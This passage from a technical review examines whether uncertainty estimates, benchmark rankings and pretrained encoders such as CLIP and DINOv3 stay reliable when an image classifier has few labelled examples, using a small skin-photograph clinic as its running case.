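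The evidence that a single wide network works this way is weaker. Kirsch searched inside one wide network trained on MNIST for ten smaller networks that differed as much as possible while still fitting the training data. Their disagreement was close to that of a fully trained ensemble of wide networks. Kirsch acknowledges that this fits the explanation but does not prove it. In a related MNIST test, wider networks disagreed less but detected unfamiliar images slightly better, because detection depends on the ranking of the scores, not their size.

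Researchers also disagree about whether uncertainty should rise with network size. Fellaji and colleagues expect it to, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Rosso and colleagues answer that many of the extra parameter settings give the same predictions, so they don't add new hypotheses. In their own results, uncertainty rose with network size under one Bayesian training method but not under Monte Carlo dropout. The low uncertainty of large networks is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than the rise in uncertainty as images are added to training sets of fewer than 1,000.

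### Power laws on larger training sets

Rosso and colleagues found a far more regular pattern. Across several kinds of network and uncertainty method, epistemic uncertainty was roughly proportional to $N^{\gamma}$ (a power law), where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\gamma$ is usually negative. If $\gamma$ is −0.5, for example, quadrupling the data halves the uncertainty. The value of $\gamma$ varied unpredictably with the network's design and the training method, and it need not be the −1 of the classical theory.

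This looks like a contradiction of the uncertainty hole, but the main image experiments covered a different range.

| Study | Task | Training examples | Epistemic uncertainty as data grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellaji and Pennerath | CIFAR10, ensemble of ResNet-18 | subsets below and above 1,000 | rises up to about 1,000, then falls |
| Rosso and colleagues | CIFAR10, ResNet and WideResNet | 12,500 to 50,000 | usually falls |
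| Rosso and colleagues | ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, vision transformer | 250,000 to 1.2 million | falls over the larger sets |
| Rosso and colleagues | Arithmetic, small language model | 5% to 90% of the possible problems | falls, with a slight rise at the end |
| Rosso and colleagues | Points on a plane, small network | 100 to 1 million | falls |

Fellaji and Pennerath's uncertainty curve turned at 1,000 images, but the smallest CIFAR10 subset in Rosso and colleagues' main experiments had 12,500, a quarter of the training set. Both studies can be right, since uncertainty could rise up to 1,000 images and then follow a power law from 12,500 onwards. But extending the power law down to 500 images would predict high uncertainty where Fellaji and Pennerath found it to be low.

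The evidence for a law is also modest, because the straight line runs through only four training-set sizes, the largest at most four times the smallest, although Rosso and colleagues averaged many of the points over ten repetitions. They propose using the law to extrapolate to larger datasets, but the clinic would need to extrapolate to smaller ones.

Two of their experiments did include low-shot training sets. In the arithmetic task, a language model had to give the remainder after adding two numbers and dividing by 97. There are fewer than 10,000 such problems, and the smallest training set had fewer than 500. In the other task, a network with two 32-unit layers had to separate two crescents of points. Here the researchers could use a slow sampling method that comes much closer to exact Bayesian inference than ensembles do, and uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew from 100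 points to a million. The theory can therefore work with little data when the inputs are simple and the inference is good, but neither condition holds for a deep network that classifies photographs.

Rosso and colleagues also found an exception on CIFAR10 itself, where epistemic uncertainty rose as the training set grew. This happened when they combined Monte Carlo dropout with a training method that seeks parameter settings where small changes have little effect on the loss. In several other experiments, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty fell with more data, although ambiguity in the test images cannot depend on the number of training images.

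### Reported uncertainty and actual error

None of these trends shows whether the reported uncertainty was correct. For that, a researcher has to know the true probability of each class, as Khorasani and colleagues did for their generated images. For each image, they measured the gap between the true probabilities $p$ and the network's probabilities $q$ by

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

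They call the average gap epistemic error, which is an actual error rather than an uncertainty the network reports. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and every network in an ensemble predicts (0.1, 0.9). The networks agree, so the reported epistemic uncertainty is zero, but the epistemic error is 1.76 nats.

With the animal photographs, the error depended on the type of network as well as on the amount of data.

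| Epistemic error (nats) by number of training images | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Vision transformer without pretraining | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

The unavoidable loss, due to images that are ambiguous even to someone who knows the true probabilities, was only 0.012 nats. With 100 training images, ResNet-18's epistemic error was about 13 times that. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty should therefore have been high for ResNet-18 at 100 images and fallen sixfold by 40,000. For the vision transformer, it should have stayed almost flat, because the extra images barely reduced the error.

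Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the ResNet family learns from small datasets much better than vision transformers do, but their other results make this less certain. For ResNet-50, a larger member of the family, they fitted a power law with an exponent of only 0.039, close to the vision transformer's 0.032. At ResNet-50's rate, 100 times as much data would cut the error by about 16%. All the networks used default training settings, which may have suited some designs better than others.

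Actual error can also rise when data are added. On generated pictures of ImageNet classes, MobileNet's epistemic error and calibration error both rose between about 2,000 and 10,000 images. An uncertainty measure that rose over that range would have been right, but it would have failed a test that only checks whether uncertainty falls with every addition of data.

### What ensembles miss

The networks in a deep ensemble differ only through randomness in training. If a clinic had happened to photograph other patients, it would have trained different networks, and an ordinary ensemble does not directly measure how different they would be.

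Jain and Bates estimated the size of this omission with the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new datasets by reweighting the existing one. They trained an ensemble on each of several reweighted datasets and split the total disagreement into a part caused by randomness in training and a part caused by changes in the data.

| Dataset | Training examples | Disagreement due to data, relative to training randomness | Ordinary ensemble's disagreement, relative to training randomness |
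|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

For CIFAR10, the two parts add up to 1.21 on this scale and the ordinary ensemble captures 0.94, or about 78%. For the skin lesions, it captures 0.83 out of 1.55, or about 54%. These shares are rough because the ratios come from lines fitted across many test images. The ensemble missed the most on the smallest dataset, but it missed nearly as much on ImageNet. The skin lesion experiment also used a pretrained network and the ImageNet experiment did not, so the four datasets do not show how the amount missed changes with dataset size.

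Jain and Bates think the results show that ensembles work because they capture the larger part of an estimate that is correct when data are plentiful. They also suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce the uncertainty of predictions more than collecting data would. That advice is risky for a clinic with 560 photographs. More networks average out the randomness of training, but they add no information about how a disease looks in patients whom nobody photographed. Neither does the bootstrap, because it only reweights the photographs the clinic already has. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the link between ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty may be weaker when data are scarce, since their proofs apply only as the dataset becomes very large.

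Networks can also share an error because none of them can represent the right answer. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides a language model's avoidable loss into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part is the improvement from combining several models, which depends on their disagreement. The invisible part is the avoidable loss that remains. Suppose the unavoidable loss is 0.3 nats, single models average 0.8, and the ensemble achieves 0.7. The avoidable loss of a single model then averages 0.5 nats, of which 0.1 is visible and 0.4 is invisible.

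They measured the visible part in dozens of public models and in a family of small models that they trained themselves. It shrank slowly as the models grew. With a typical exponent of 0.12, a model ten times larger has about 24% less disagreement. The invisible part shrank faster, so the visible part made up a growing share of the avoidable loss. Lower disagreement among large models can therefore be a sign of better models, although Kirsch treats it as a warning, as do Fellaji and Pennerath.

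The amount of training data mattered less. In the small models, disagreement changed little once the training text exceeded 25 bytes per parameter. Rosso and colleagues' test on a pretrained language model showed no change at all. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that Rosso and colleagues' power laws describe only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. Their own division depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss, because nobody knows the true probability of each next word. Language models also train on billions of words, so the results are better evidence of what disagreement can measure than of how it behaves with 560 examples.

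Models disagree less when they share part of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a curve to their results for language models, and it implies that two models that share the first half of their training and then continue separately disagree about 63% less than two independent models would. If they share the first 90%, they disagree about 82% less. Classifiers built on one frozen encoder also share most of what they have learned, so a clinic that uses an ensemble of them may find that they agree even where the encoder is wrong.

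Forcing models to differ did not solve this. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded disagreement during training, the models disagreed more, but each predicted the text less accurately, which cancelled most of the benefit. The conflictual ensemble avoided that loss of accuracy but also did not get better at identifying its mistakes.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The simplest useful experiment would cover the gap between the two image studies by training ensembles of the same network on CIFAR10 subsets of 50 to 50,000 images, with several random draws and separately chosen training settings at each size. If disagreement still rose with data up to about 1,000 images, poor settings would be an unlikely explanation. If it fell across the whole range, the low disagreement reported for small datasets would come from faulty training rather than from having little data.

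The two terms of the entropy formula would help identify why the networks agreed. If they had learned too little, the average entropy of their separate predictions would be close to its maximum, 2.30 nats for ten classes. If they had all converged on the same confident answers, it would be close to zero. Longer training might fix the first problem but would probably make the second worse.

With generated images like those of Khorasani and colleagues, a researcher could then check the reported uncertainty by comparing each ensemble's disagreement with its actual error, image by image, at every training-set size. Training some of the networks on newly generated datasets would also show how much disagreement the ordinary ensemble misses, without being limited to existing images as the bootstrap is. The Bayesian case would still hold if disagreement was highest where the actual error was largest,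 even if the reported uncertainty was too low.

A clinic can run a weaker version of this check on its own data by testing whether disagreement is higher for its network's mistakes than for its correct answers. But if the clinic set aside 56 of its 560 photographs for this and the network got about 70% of them right, it would have only about 17 mistakes to examine, or two or three for each disease.

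## Do methods chosen on large benchmarks work on small and practical datasets?

A clinic with 560 skin photographs cannot try every network design and training method, so it will probably choose ones that did well on a large benchmark. That works only if the methods rank in much the same order on the clinic's own data. For pretrained networks, the ranking mostly carries over to other photographs from the web, but only weakly to images collected for a practical purpose. With a few hundred training images and no pretraining, the training settings can matter more than the method.

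### From ImageNet to other web photographs

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 network designs, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 public datasets of subjects such as food, birds, cars and aircraft. After fine-tuning, the correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average performance on the 12 datasets was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With the networks frozen and a simple classifier trained on top, the correlation was 0.99.

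The ranking was much less dependable without pretraining. When the researchers trained the same designs from scratch, the correlation was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images. On the seven smaller ones it was 0.29, which is too low to rule out chance.

Even the correlation of 0.99 depends on retraining every network on ImageNet with the same settings, as Kornblith and colleagues did, and few users can do that. When they used the versions that developers had published, the correlation for frozen networks was low and could have been due to chance. Some developers had used techniques such as label smoothing to raise ImageNet accuracy. These techniques changed it by less than one percentage point but made the frozen features much worse for other tasks, by about as much as the gap between the best and worst designs. Fine-tuning the whole network made the problem much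 smaller.

### From ImageNet to practical tasks

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, ran a similar test on six datasets collected for practical tasks, such as grading eye disease in diabetics. They took 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet, where their accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%, and fine-tuned each one on each task with many settings.

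Early progress on ImageNet did carry over. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, scored 0.38 out of 1 on locating proteins in microscope images. VGG-13, designed about two years later, scored 0.68. After that, the gains mostly stopped. The table describes straight lines fitted to the 14 networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet.

| Task | Training images | Measure | Correlation | Slope |
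|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 14,071 | accuracy | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | weighted kappa | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | F1 score | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 46,372 | AUROC | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 17,118 | accuracy | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | accuracy | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement with the doctors' grades and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The F1 score falls as missed cases or false alarms increase. The AUROC measures how well the network ranks melanomas above harmless lesions.

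The slope is how many points the task score (on a scale of 0 to 100) rises for each extra percentage point of ImageNet accuracy. The 14 networks range from 71.6% to 83.4% in ImageNet accuracy. Over that range, a slope of 0.29 predicts a gain of about 3.4 points, a slope of 0.11 about 1.3 points, and a slope of 0.01 about 0.1 points.

Even the steeper slopes are uncertain. With 14 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the six does. The result for proteins also depends heavily on the type of network. All three vision transformers scored below 0.62 and all 11 convolutional networks scored above 0.67, although one transformer was more accurate on ImageNet than several of the convolutional networks.

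Some designs seem to work better than others on practical images, but ImageNet accuracy does not reliably identify them. EfficientNet B4 had the highest ImageNet accuracy of all 19 networks, 11.8 percentage points above VGG-13, yet VGG-13 did better on four of the six tasks. ConvNeXt-tiny, which had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as EfficientNet B4, came first or second on five.

A network's results on other practical tasks often predicted its performance on a new one better than its ImageNet accuracy did. Fang and colleagues ranked the 19 networks by their average score on five of the tasks and compared this with their ranking on the sixth. For the camera-trap photographs, the rank correlation was 0.93, against 0.58 for a ranking by ImageNet accuracy. For eye disease, it was 0.70 against 0.30. The two rankings predicted performance about equally well for melanoma and proteins. The clinic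 would probably learn more from a network's results on other practical images than from its ImageNet accuracy.

Even the smallest of these datasets has five times as many training images as the clinic, so they test whether results carry over to practical data more than whether they carry over to small data. The slopes also don't suggest that size is what matters, since they are close to zero for both the 2,930 eye photographs and the 21,600 satellite images.

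### Had the tasks reached a ceiling?

Accuracy on a task may also fail to rise with ImageNet accuracy because the task is too easy to separate good networks from mediocre ones. On MNIST, for example, even a network with a mediocre ImageNet score reaches 99% accuracy.

Fang and colleagues could check for this because four of their datasets came from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. Many teams had worked on each task, so the winning scores roughly showed what was possible. The winning entry in the eye disease competition scored 0.936 on a hidden test set. Fang and colleagues added training data, used larger and more varied images, and submitted three of their own networks. Of these, the ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890.

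The winning entry combined several networks. One of them, an Inception-ResNet v2, scored 0.927 alone, while the same design scored 0.896 when Fang and colleagues trained it. Scores on the task could therefore still be improved without a newer design. In their tests, Fang and colleagues raised the score by about 0.03 by varying the colour, angle and position of the training images.

The cassava competition gave a similar result. The winning team's three networks had accuracies of 89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8%, even though one was a compact MobileNet. Combining them gave 91.3%. On the satellite task, by contrast, most of the networks exceeded 99%, so the slope of zero there probably does reflect a ceiling.

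### Why the two studies disagree

Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the images came from. All 12 datasets in the earlier study came from the web, as ImageNet did, and many of their makers had used keyword searches. A large collection of web images used to train a network probably includes pictures like these, but it may include few microscope slides or retina scans.

They ruled out several other explanations. The fine-tuning procedure was not the cause, because ImageNet accuracy again predicted the results well when they fine-tuned their networks on CIFAR10 with their own procedure. CIFAR10 has only ten classes, so the number of classes is also an unlikely cause. The training sets in the two studies were similar in size.

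The contrast between the published correlations is still somewhat exaggerated, because Kornblith and colleagues averaged each network's performance over 12 datasets before calculating the correlation, which removes much of the random variation. Fang and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each task.

Visual distance from ImageNet does not fully explain the results either. On a standard measure of how much two image collections differ, most of the practical datasets were further from ImageNet than the web datasets. But one web dataset of aircraft was further away than the camera-trap photographs, and the protein images were the furthest away yet had the steepest slope.

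### Current pretrained models

Newer models, many of them trained on far more than ImageNet, show a similar pattern. Stevens (2025), in *BioBench*, tested 46 pretrained models on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying fungi, plankton and individual whales. Each model was kept frozen, and only a simple classifier on top was trained. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the models' average scores. The rank correlation between the two was 0.55 for all the models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet, though the second figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.65).

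Stevens estimates that when two models both score above 75% on ImageNet, the one with the higher score does worse on the ecology tasks about 30% of the time. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the formula used for the estimate is exact only for a different kind of rank correlation, which usually gives lower values. BioCLIP 2, a model trained on pictures of living things, had an average of 41.7 points on the ecology tasks and 80.0% accuracy on ImageNet, while the general-purpose AIMv2 had 36.9 points and 86.7%.

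ImageNet accuracy was still of some use as a guide. SigLIP 2 had the highest ImageNet accuracy among the leading models of each family and also the highest average on the ecology tasks. This test did not cover data scarcity, as the nine datasets together contain 3.1 million images.

In industrial inspection, the benefit of a newer pretrained model depended on how researchers adapted it. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) compared ordinary ImageNet pretraining with DINOv3, a recent model trained on a huge collection of unlabelled web images. With its weights frozen, DINOv3 had no consistent advantage and clearly failed on X-ray images. After full fine-tuning on colour photographs, it was best at marking out defects.

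Only one of these recent studies tested models with few labels. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew thousands of small tasks from ten datasets. The choice of pretrained model affected accuracy most, and larger pretraining datasets helped considerably. Elaborate adaptation methods were often hardly better than ordinary fine-tuning. These findings are compatible with Fang and colleagues' results, because their 19 main networks were all pretrained on ImageNet and differed mostly in design. Fang and colleagues also tried CLIP models, which were pretrained on a much larger collection of web images and captions. The largest CLIP model beat all 19 networks on every task, but it also used larger images, and CLIP versions of smaller designs beat their ImageNet counterparts on only some tasks.

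### Ordinary training with tuned settings

The studies discussed so far compare pretrained networks. Researchers have also proposed many methods for training on small datasets from scratch. Brigato and colleagues tested ten of these methods, published between 2017 and 2021, on five datasets with 30 to 80 training images per class. For every method on every dataset, they ran an automatic search for good training settings. They did the same for an ordinary network, which they also trained with the settings that researchers commonly use on large datasets.

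| Balanced accuracy | Ordinary network, usual settings | Ordinary network, tuned | Harmonic Networks, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (ciFAIR-10) | 46.5% | 55.2% | 58.0% |
| Birds | 53.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Skin diseases | 57.3% | 64.5% | 69.7% |
| Satellite images | 83.5% | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| Medieval manuscripts | 48.1% | 70.2% | 77.3% |
| Average | 57.7% | 70.2% | 74.0% |

Tuning raised the ordinary network's average by nearly 13 percentage points. After that, only one specialised method, Harmonic Networks, had a higher average. It builds its image filters from a fixed set of wave patterns, so it learns only how to combine them. The other nine methods averaged between 59.7% and 69.8%, although some beat the tuned ordinary network on individual datasets.

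The original papers compared many of these methods with poorly tuned networks, which made the methods look better. One paper reported 44.5% accuracy on the bird photographs for its method and 37.2% for an ordinary network of the same size. When Brigato and colleagues tuned both, the ordinary network did better, with 65.8% against 56.0% for the method.

Three settings made most of the difference:

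- The batch size is the number of images the network processes before each update of its parameters. The search chose batches of 8 to 25 images.
- The learning rate is usually 0.1 on large datasets, but the search chose values between 0.0007 and 0.005.
- Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every update, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training images. The usual value was 0.0001, and the search chose values between 0.002 and 0.06.

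For the skin photographs, the chosen weight decay was about 400 times the usual value, and the learning rate was about 145 times smaller than usual. Someone who copied the settings from an ImageNet experiment would therefore start far from the best ones.

Tuning only one of these settings can also make a comparison unfair. An earlier paper compared the ordinary loss with the cosine loss, tuning the learning rate for both but keeping the weight decay at a small fixed value. Brigato and colleagues found that the cosine loss was better at six of the eight weight decay values they tried. The ordinary loss did better only when they tuned both settings together.

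### Tuning with few validation images

Researchers normally choose settings by training on part of the data and comparing the results on the rest, called the validation set. Brigato and colleagues used about 40% of the training images for validation while choosing settings, then retrained on all of them. With 560 skin photographs, that leaves 336 for training and 224 for validation, or 32 validation photographs per disease.

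An accuracy of 65% measured on 224 images has a standard error of about three percentage points. The search tried 100 combinations of settings on the skin photographs, so the best score was probably partly due to luck. A poor choice of settings can also lower accuracy substantially. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the benchmark, reported accuracy on 500 everyday images of about 46% with the usual settings and 58% with the best ones. Training failed completely with some settings close to the best ones.

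The two versions of the benchmark also show how much a result can depend on the sample and the search. On the five datasets they share, Harmonic Networks beat the tuned ordinary network by an average of 0.7 percentage points in 2021 and 3.8 points in 2022. In 2021, the ordinary network did better on the everyday objects and the manuscripts. The 2021 version used one training sample and one search per dataset. The 2022 version averaged the results of three searches, each with a different training sample except on the birds.

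The problem remains with pretrained models. Luo and colleagues found that the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on one labelled satellite image per class could be below 50% or above 80%, depending on which images they drew. The best settings also changed with the draw. Cross-validation, which holds out different training images in turn for validation, led to poor settings with only a few images per class and is impossible with only one.

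Many researchers have tuned their methods on a large validation set that a real user with few labels would not have. According to *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), leading ways of adapting models such as CLIP beat a simple classifier only when researchers tuned them on the target task. In *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026), methods that mix two sources of information about each class were less accurate than a simple classifier that needs no validation images, even with the best possible mixing ratio.

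One way to manage without a validation set is to train a model with several settings and combine the predictions, as Luo and colleagues do. On the satellite images, nine individual settings gave accuracies from 42% to 71%, and the combination gave about 71%. On aircraft, the combination was slightly better than any single setting.

In *Twin*, Brigato and Mougiakakou (2024) choose the learning rate and weight decay from the training results alone. If none of the settings lets the network fit all its training images, they take the one with the lowest training loss. Otherwise, they choose the network with the smallest parameters among those that fit all the images. Across 37 combinations of dataset and network, accuracy was on average within 1.3 percentage points of what they got by choosing the settings on the test set. The rule relies on a relationship between training loss and test loss that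 they observed in their experiments but do not expect to hold in every case. If it holds for the skin photographs, the clinic could keep all 224 validation images for other uses, such as checking calibration.

### Rankings by accuracy and rankings by reliability

Neither Fang and colleagues nor Brigato and colleagues measured calibration, and a network that ranks first on one measure may not rank first on another. In Fang and colleagues' melanoma task, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more clearly ahead when the researchers measured accuracy instead of AUROC. Only 8.8% of the images showed melanoma, so accuracy mostly reflects how well a network recognises harmless lesions. Similarly, in Krumpl and colleagues' tests on ImageNet networks, advanced training methods that raised accuracy worsened the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

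The benefits of tuning also cast some doubt on Valdenegro-Toro's comparison of uncertainty methods, which used the same training settings for ten images as for 50,000. If the usual settings can lower an ordinary network's accuracy by 13 points on small datasets, they may also change which uncertainty method performs best. Strong weight decay might also reduce overconfidence, because smaller parameters tend to produce smaller scores. Researchers could test this by repeating Brigato and colleagues' benchmark with the same searches and recording each network's calibration error along with its accuracy.

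## Does pretraining make models with few labels reliable?

Pretraining greatly reduces the number of labelled images a task needs, and a pretrained model's confidence is often fairly well calibrated before the model is adapted to the task. Adapting it can worsen calibration, though simple corrections undo most of this on ordinary photographs. Calibration errors can be larger on medical images, and pretraining helped little in one test with deliberately altered images.

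Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2019 that pretraining improves reliability, and Tran and colleagues tested the idea on many tasks with *Plex* in 2022. Both studies used older models. The clinic with 560 skin photographs would now be more likely to choose an encoder such as DINOv3 or a newer relative of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions.

### Why a frozen encoder needs few labels

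A mid-sized DINO encoder has about 86 million parameters and turns each picture into 768 numbers. If pictures of the same disease already get similar numbers, the clinic only has to train a linear classifier, which scores each disease by a weighted sum of those numbers. For seven diseases, the classifier has 5,383 parameters.

The clinic still has fewer photographs (560) than there are dimensions representing each one (768). A linear classifier can almost always separate so few points perfectly, whatever their labels, so it could fit all the photographs even if some labels were wrong. Further training would then increase both the scores and the classifier's confidence, as it does in networks trained from scratch. Researchers limit this by penalising large weights.

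Bensaid and colleagues measured how accurate such classifiers are on eleven public datasets. They compared the results from their DINOv3 encoder with the best that earlier researchers had reported for a CLIP encoder of the same size.

| Average accuracy by labelled images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, linear classifier | 62.0% | 71.3% | 78.9% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
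| CLIP, best peer-reviewed result | 76.1% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 84.9% |
| CLIP, best result including preprints | 76.1% | 77.9% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 86.8% |
| PE-Core-L, linear classifier using class names | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 91.4% |

With one image per class, DINOv3 was 14 percentage points behind the best CLIP method. With eight images per class, it was ahead of every peer-reviewed result and within one percentage point of the best preprint. DINOv3 has no text encoder to use the class names, so a single unusual picture can mislead the classifier. PE-Core-L, a larger and newer model trained on images and text, reached 83.8% from the class names alone.

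Most of the eleven datasets contain everyday subjects such as pets, cars and food, and the encoders may have learned from very similar pictures. Bensaid and colleagues checked for this by adding image features from different encoders to SigLIP, another image-and-text model. With 16 images per class, SigLIP alone reached 85.0%. SigLIP with DINOv3 reached 88.3%, and SigLIP with an encoder whose pretraining images were not selected for similarity to benchmark pictures reached 86.9%. Similarity may explain part of DINOv3's advantage, but the two encoders also differ in size and design.

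### How many photographs a class name is worth

Bensaid and colleagues also derived a way to express the value of a class name as a number of labelled images. Suppose the encoder scatters the pictures of a class around an unknown centre with variance $\sigma^2$, and places the class name near the same centre with an error of variance $\tau^2$. Given $n$ labelled pictures with average position $\bar{x}$ and a name at position $t$, the best estimate of the centre is

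$$\hat{m} = \frac{n\bar{x} + \kappa t}{n + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

The name therefore counts as much as $\kappa$ photographs. For example, if $\sigma^2$ is 0.6 and $\tau^2$ is 0.15, it counts as much as four. The name has 80% of the weight when the clinic has one photograph of the disease, but only 20% when it has 16. The variance of the estimate is $\sigma^2/(n+\kappa)$, which is 0.12 for one photograph and the name, the same as for five photographs without the name. One photograph alone gives a variance of 0.6.

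To find $\kappa$ for real encoders, the researchers tried several values and kept the one that gave the highest validation accuracy. The best value was four for CLIP, eight for PE-Core, and one for a DINOv2 encoder paired with a text component trained on only 12 million captions.

These values are averages over many classes. The name of an uncommon skin disease may rarely appear in captions, so the encoder may place it far from pictures of the disease, and the name may help much less than four photographs would. Giving it the usual weight would then pull the classifier away from those pictures, most strongly when the clinic has the fewest photographs to correct the error.

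### Calibration after prompt tuning

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts, such as "a photo of a cat", and choosing the closest match. Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with lists of numbers learned from labelled images, and leaves the encoders frozen. CoOp, an early method, does this only for the text. MaPLe adds learned numbers to both the text and image encoders.

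In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) measured how prompt tuning affects calibration on eleven datasets. They tuned CLIP on some of each dataset's classes, with 16 labelled images per class, and tested it on those classes and on the rest, for which it had only the class names.

| | Accuracy, tuned classes | ECE, tuned classes | Accuracy, new classes | ECE, new classes |
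|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 69.5% | 3.58% | 74.3% | 4.43% |
| CoOp | 81.0% | 6.35% | 68.3% | 12.45% |
| CoOp with correction | 82.6% | 2.93% | 69.3% | 4.79% |
| MaPLe | 82.4% | 3.19% | 75.2% | 5.76% |
| MaPLe with correction | 82.8% | 2.78% | 75.1% | 4.23% |

The largest calibration errors, 12.45% for CoOp and 5.76% for MaPLe, are for the new classes. If the clinic has photographs of all seven diseases and never adds another disease, the figures for the tuned classes are more relevant. On those classes, MaPLe was slightly better calibrated than the untuned model and much more accurate.

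Tuned models tended to be underconfident on the classes they were tuned on and overconfident on new ones. Underconfidence would send too many patients to the doctor. Overconfidence is more dangerous, and it would affect the clinic if somebody added an eighth disease by typing in its name.

Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, explain both errors by the angles between the texts' positions. If $\theta$ is the angle between two classes, the ratio of their probabilities cannot exceed

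$$e^{2s\sin(\theta/2)}$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor, about 100 in CLIP. At an angle of two degrees, the limit is about 33 to 1, which allows a confidence of up to 97%. If tuning draws the classes together until the angle is one degree, the limit falls to 5.7 to 1, and no picture can get a confidence above 85% for either class. For the new classes, the trouble is that tuning moves their names away from the positions learned in pretraining, and there are no labelled pictures to show that the new positions are wrong.

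Both groups correct these errors by adding terms to the training loss. Sharifdeen and colleagues reward a large and steady gap between the scores of the correct class and the next-best class. They also keep the average position and spread of the class texts close to those in the original CLIP. Ahamed and colleagues push each class away from its nearest neighbour and penalise movement from its original position. MaPLe's calibration error on new classes was 6.18%; the push alone raised it to 6.80%, and the penalty alone lowered it to 4.28%. Staying close to the pretrained model therefore seems to matter most for classes without labelled images.

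Across nine tuning methods and ten datasets, their full correction lowered the average error on new classes from 5.98% to 3.86%, compared with 4.65% for untuned CLIP. With SigLIP, the correction lowered the error from 4.31% to 3.69%, but the untuned model had a lower error of 3.22%. MMRL, a more recent tuning method, had an error of 3.72% on CLIP without any correction, so the clinic might avoid much of the problem by not using CoOp.

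Temperature scaling may be enough if the list of diseases is fixed. In Sharifdeen and colleagues' tests, it cut CoOp's calibration error to 2.96% on the tuned classes, about the same as their own correction, but only to 9.45% on the new ones. These comparisons are not exact, because the results appear to come from different training runs. Accuracy on the tuned classes also rose from 81.0% to 83.1%, and temperature scaling cannot change a model's accuracy.

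Some results were also worse than the averages. On pictures of aircraft, which CLIP distinguishes poorly, CoOp's calibration error was 25.7% for the tuned classes and 30.4% for the new ones. The correction reduced these to 5.0% and 10.6%. Ahamed and colleagues tried 4 to 32 images per class and found that, without a correction, using more images improved calibration on the tuned classes but worsened it on the new ones. They warn that their correction may help less with only one image per class or with images very unlike those used in pretraining.

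Tuning can damage calibration even when it uses no labels. One method makes 64 altered copies of a single test picture, keeps those with the most confident predictions, and adjusts the prompt to make their average prediction more certain. Because no label shows whether the answer is right, this also raises confidence in wrong answers. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, found that the method improved CLIP's average accuracy from 64.0% to 65.2% but raised its calibration error from 4.33% to 11.30%. They then rescaled the tuned model's scores to match the untuned model's confidence, which lowered the error to 4.28% without changing the accuracy. This repair relies on the untuned model being well calibrated, which the clinic would have to check on its own photographs.

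### Detecting defects from one good example

AnomalyDINO, a detector built on frozen DINOv2 features, needs only pictures of good parts. It divides each of these pictures into small patches and stores their features. For each patch of a new picture, it finds the most similar stored patch and measures the distance between their features. The anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances.

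Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, tested a DINOv2-based anomaly detector on MVTec AD. With one reference image per category, it ranked faulty parts above good ones with an AUROC of 0.965. But when they treated its score as the probability of a defect, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.426. With 16 reference images, the AUROC rose to 0.983 while the ECE worsened to 0.483.

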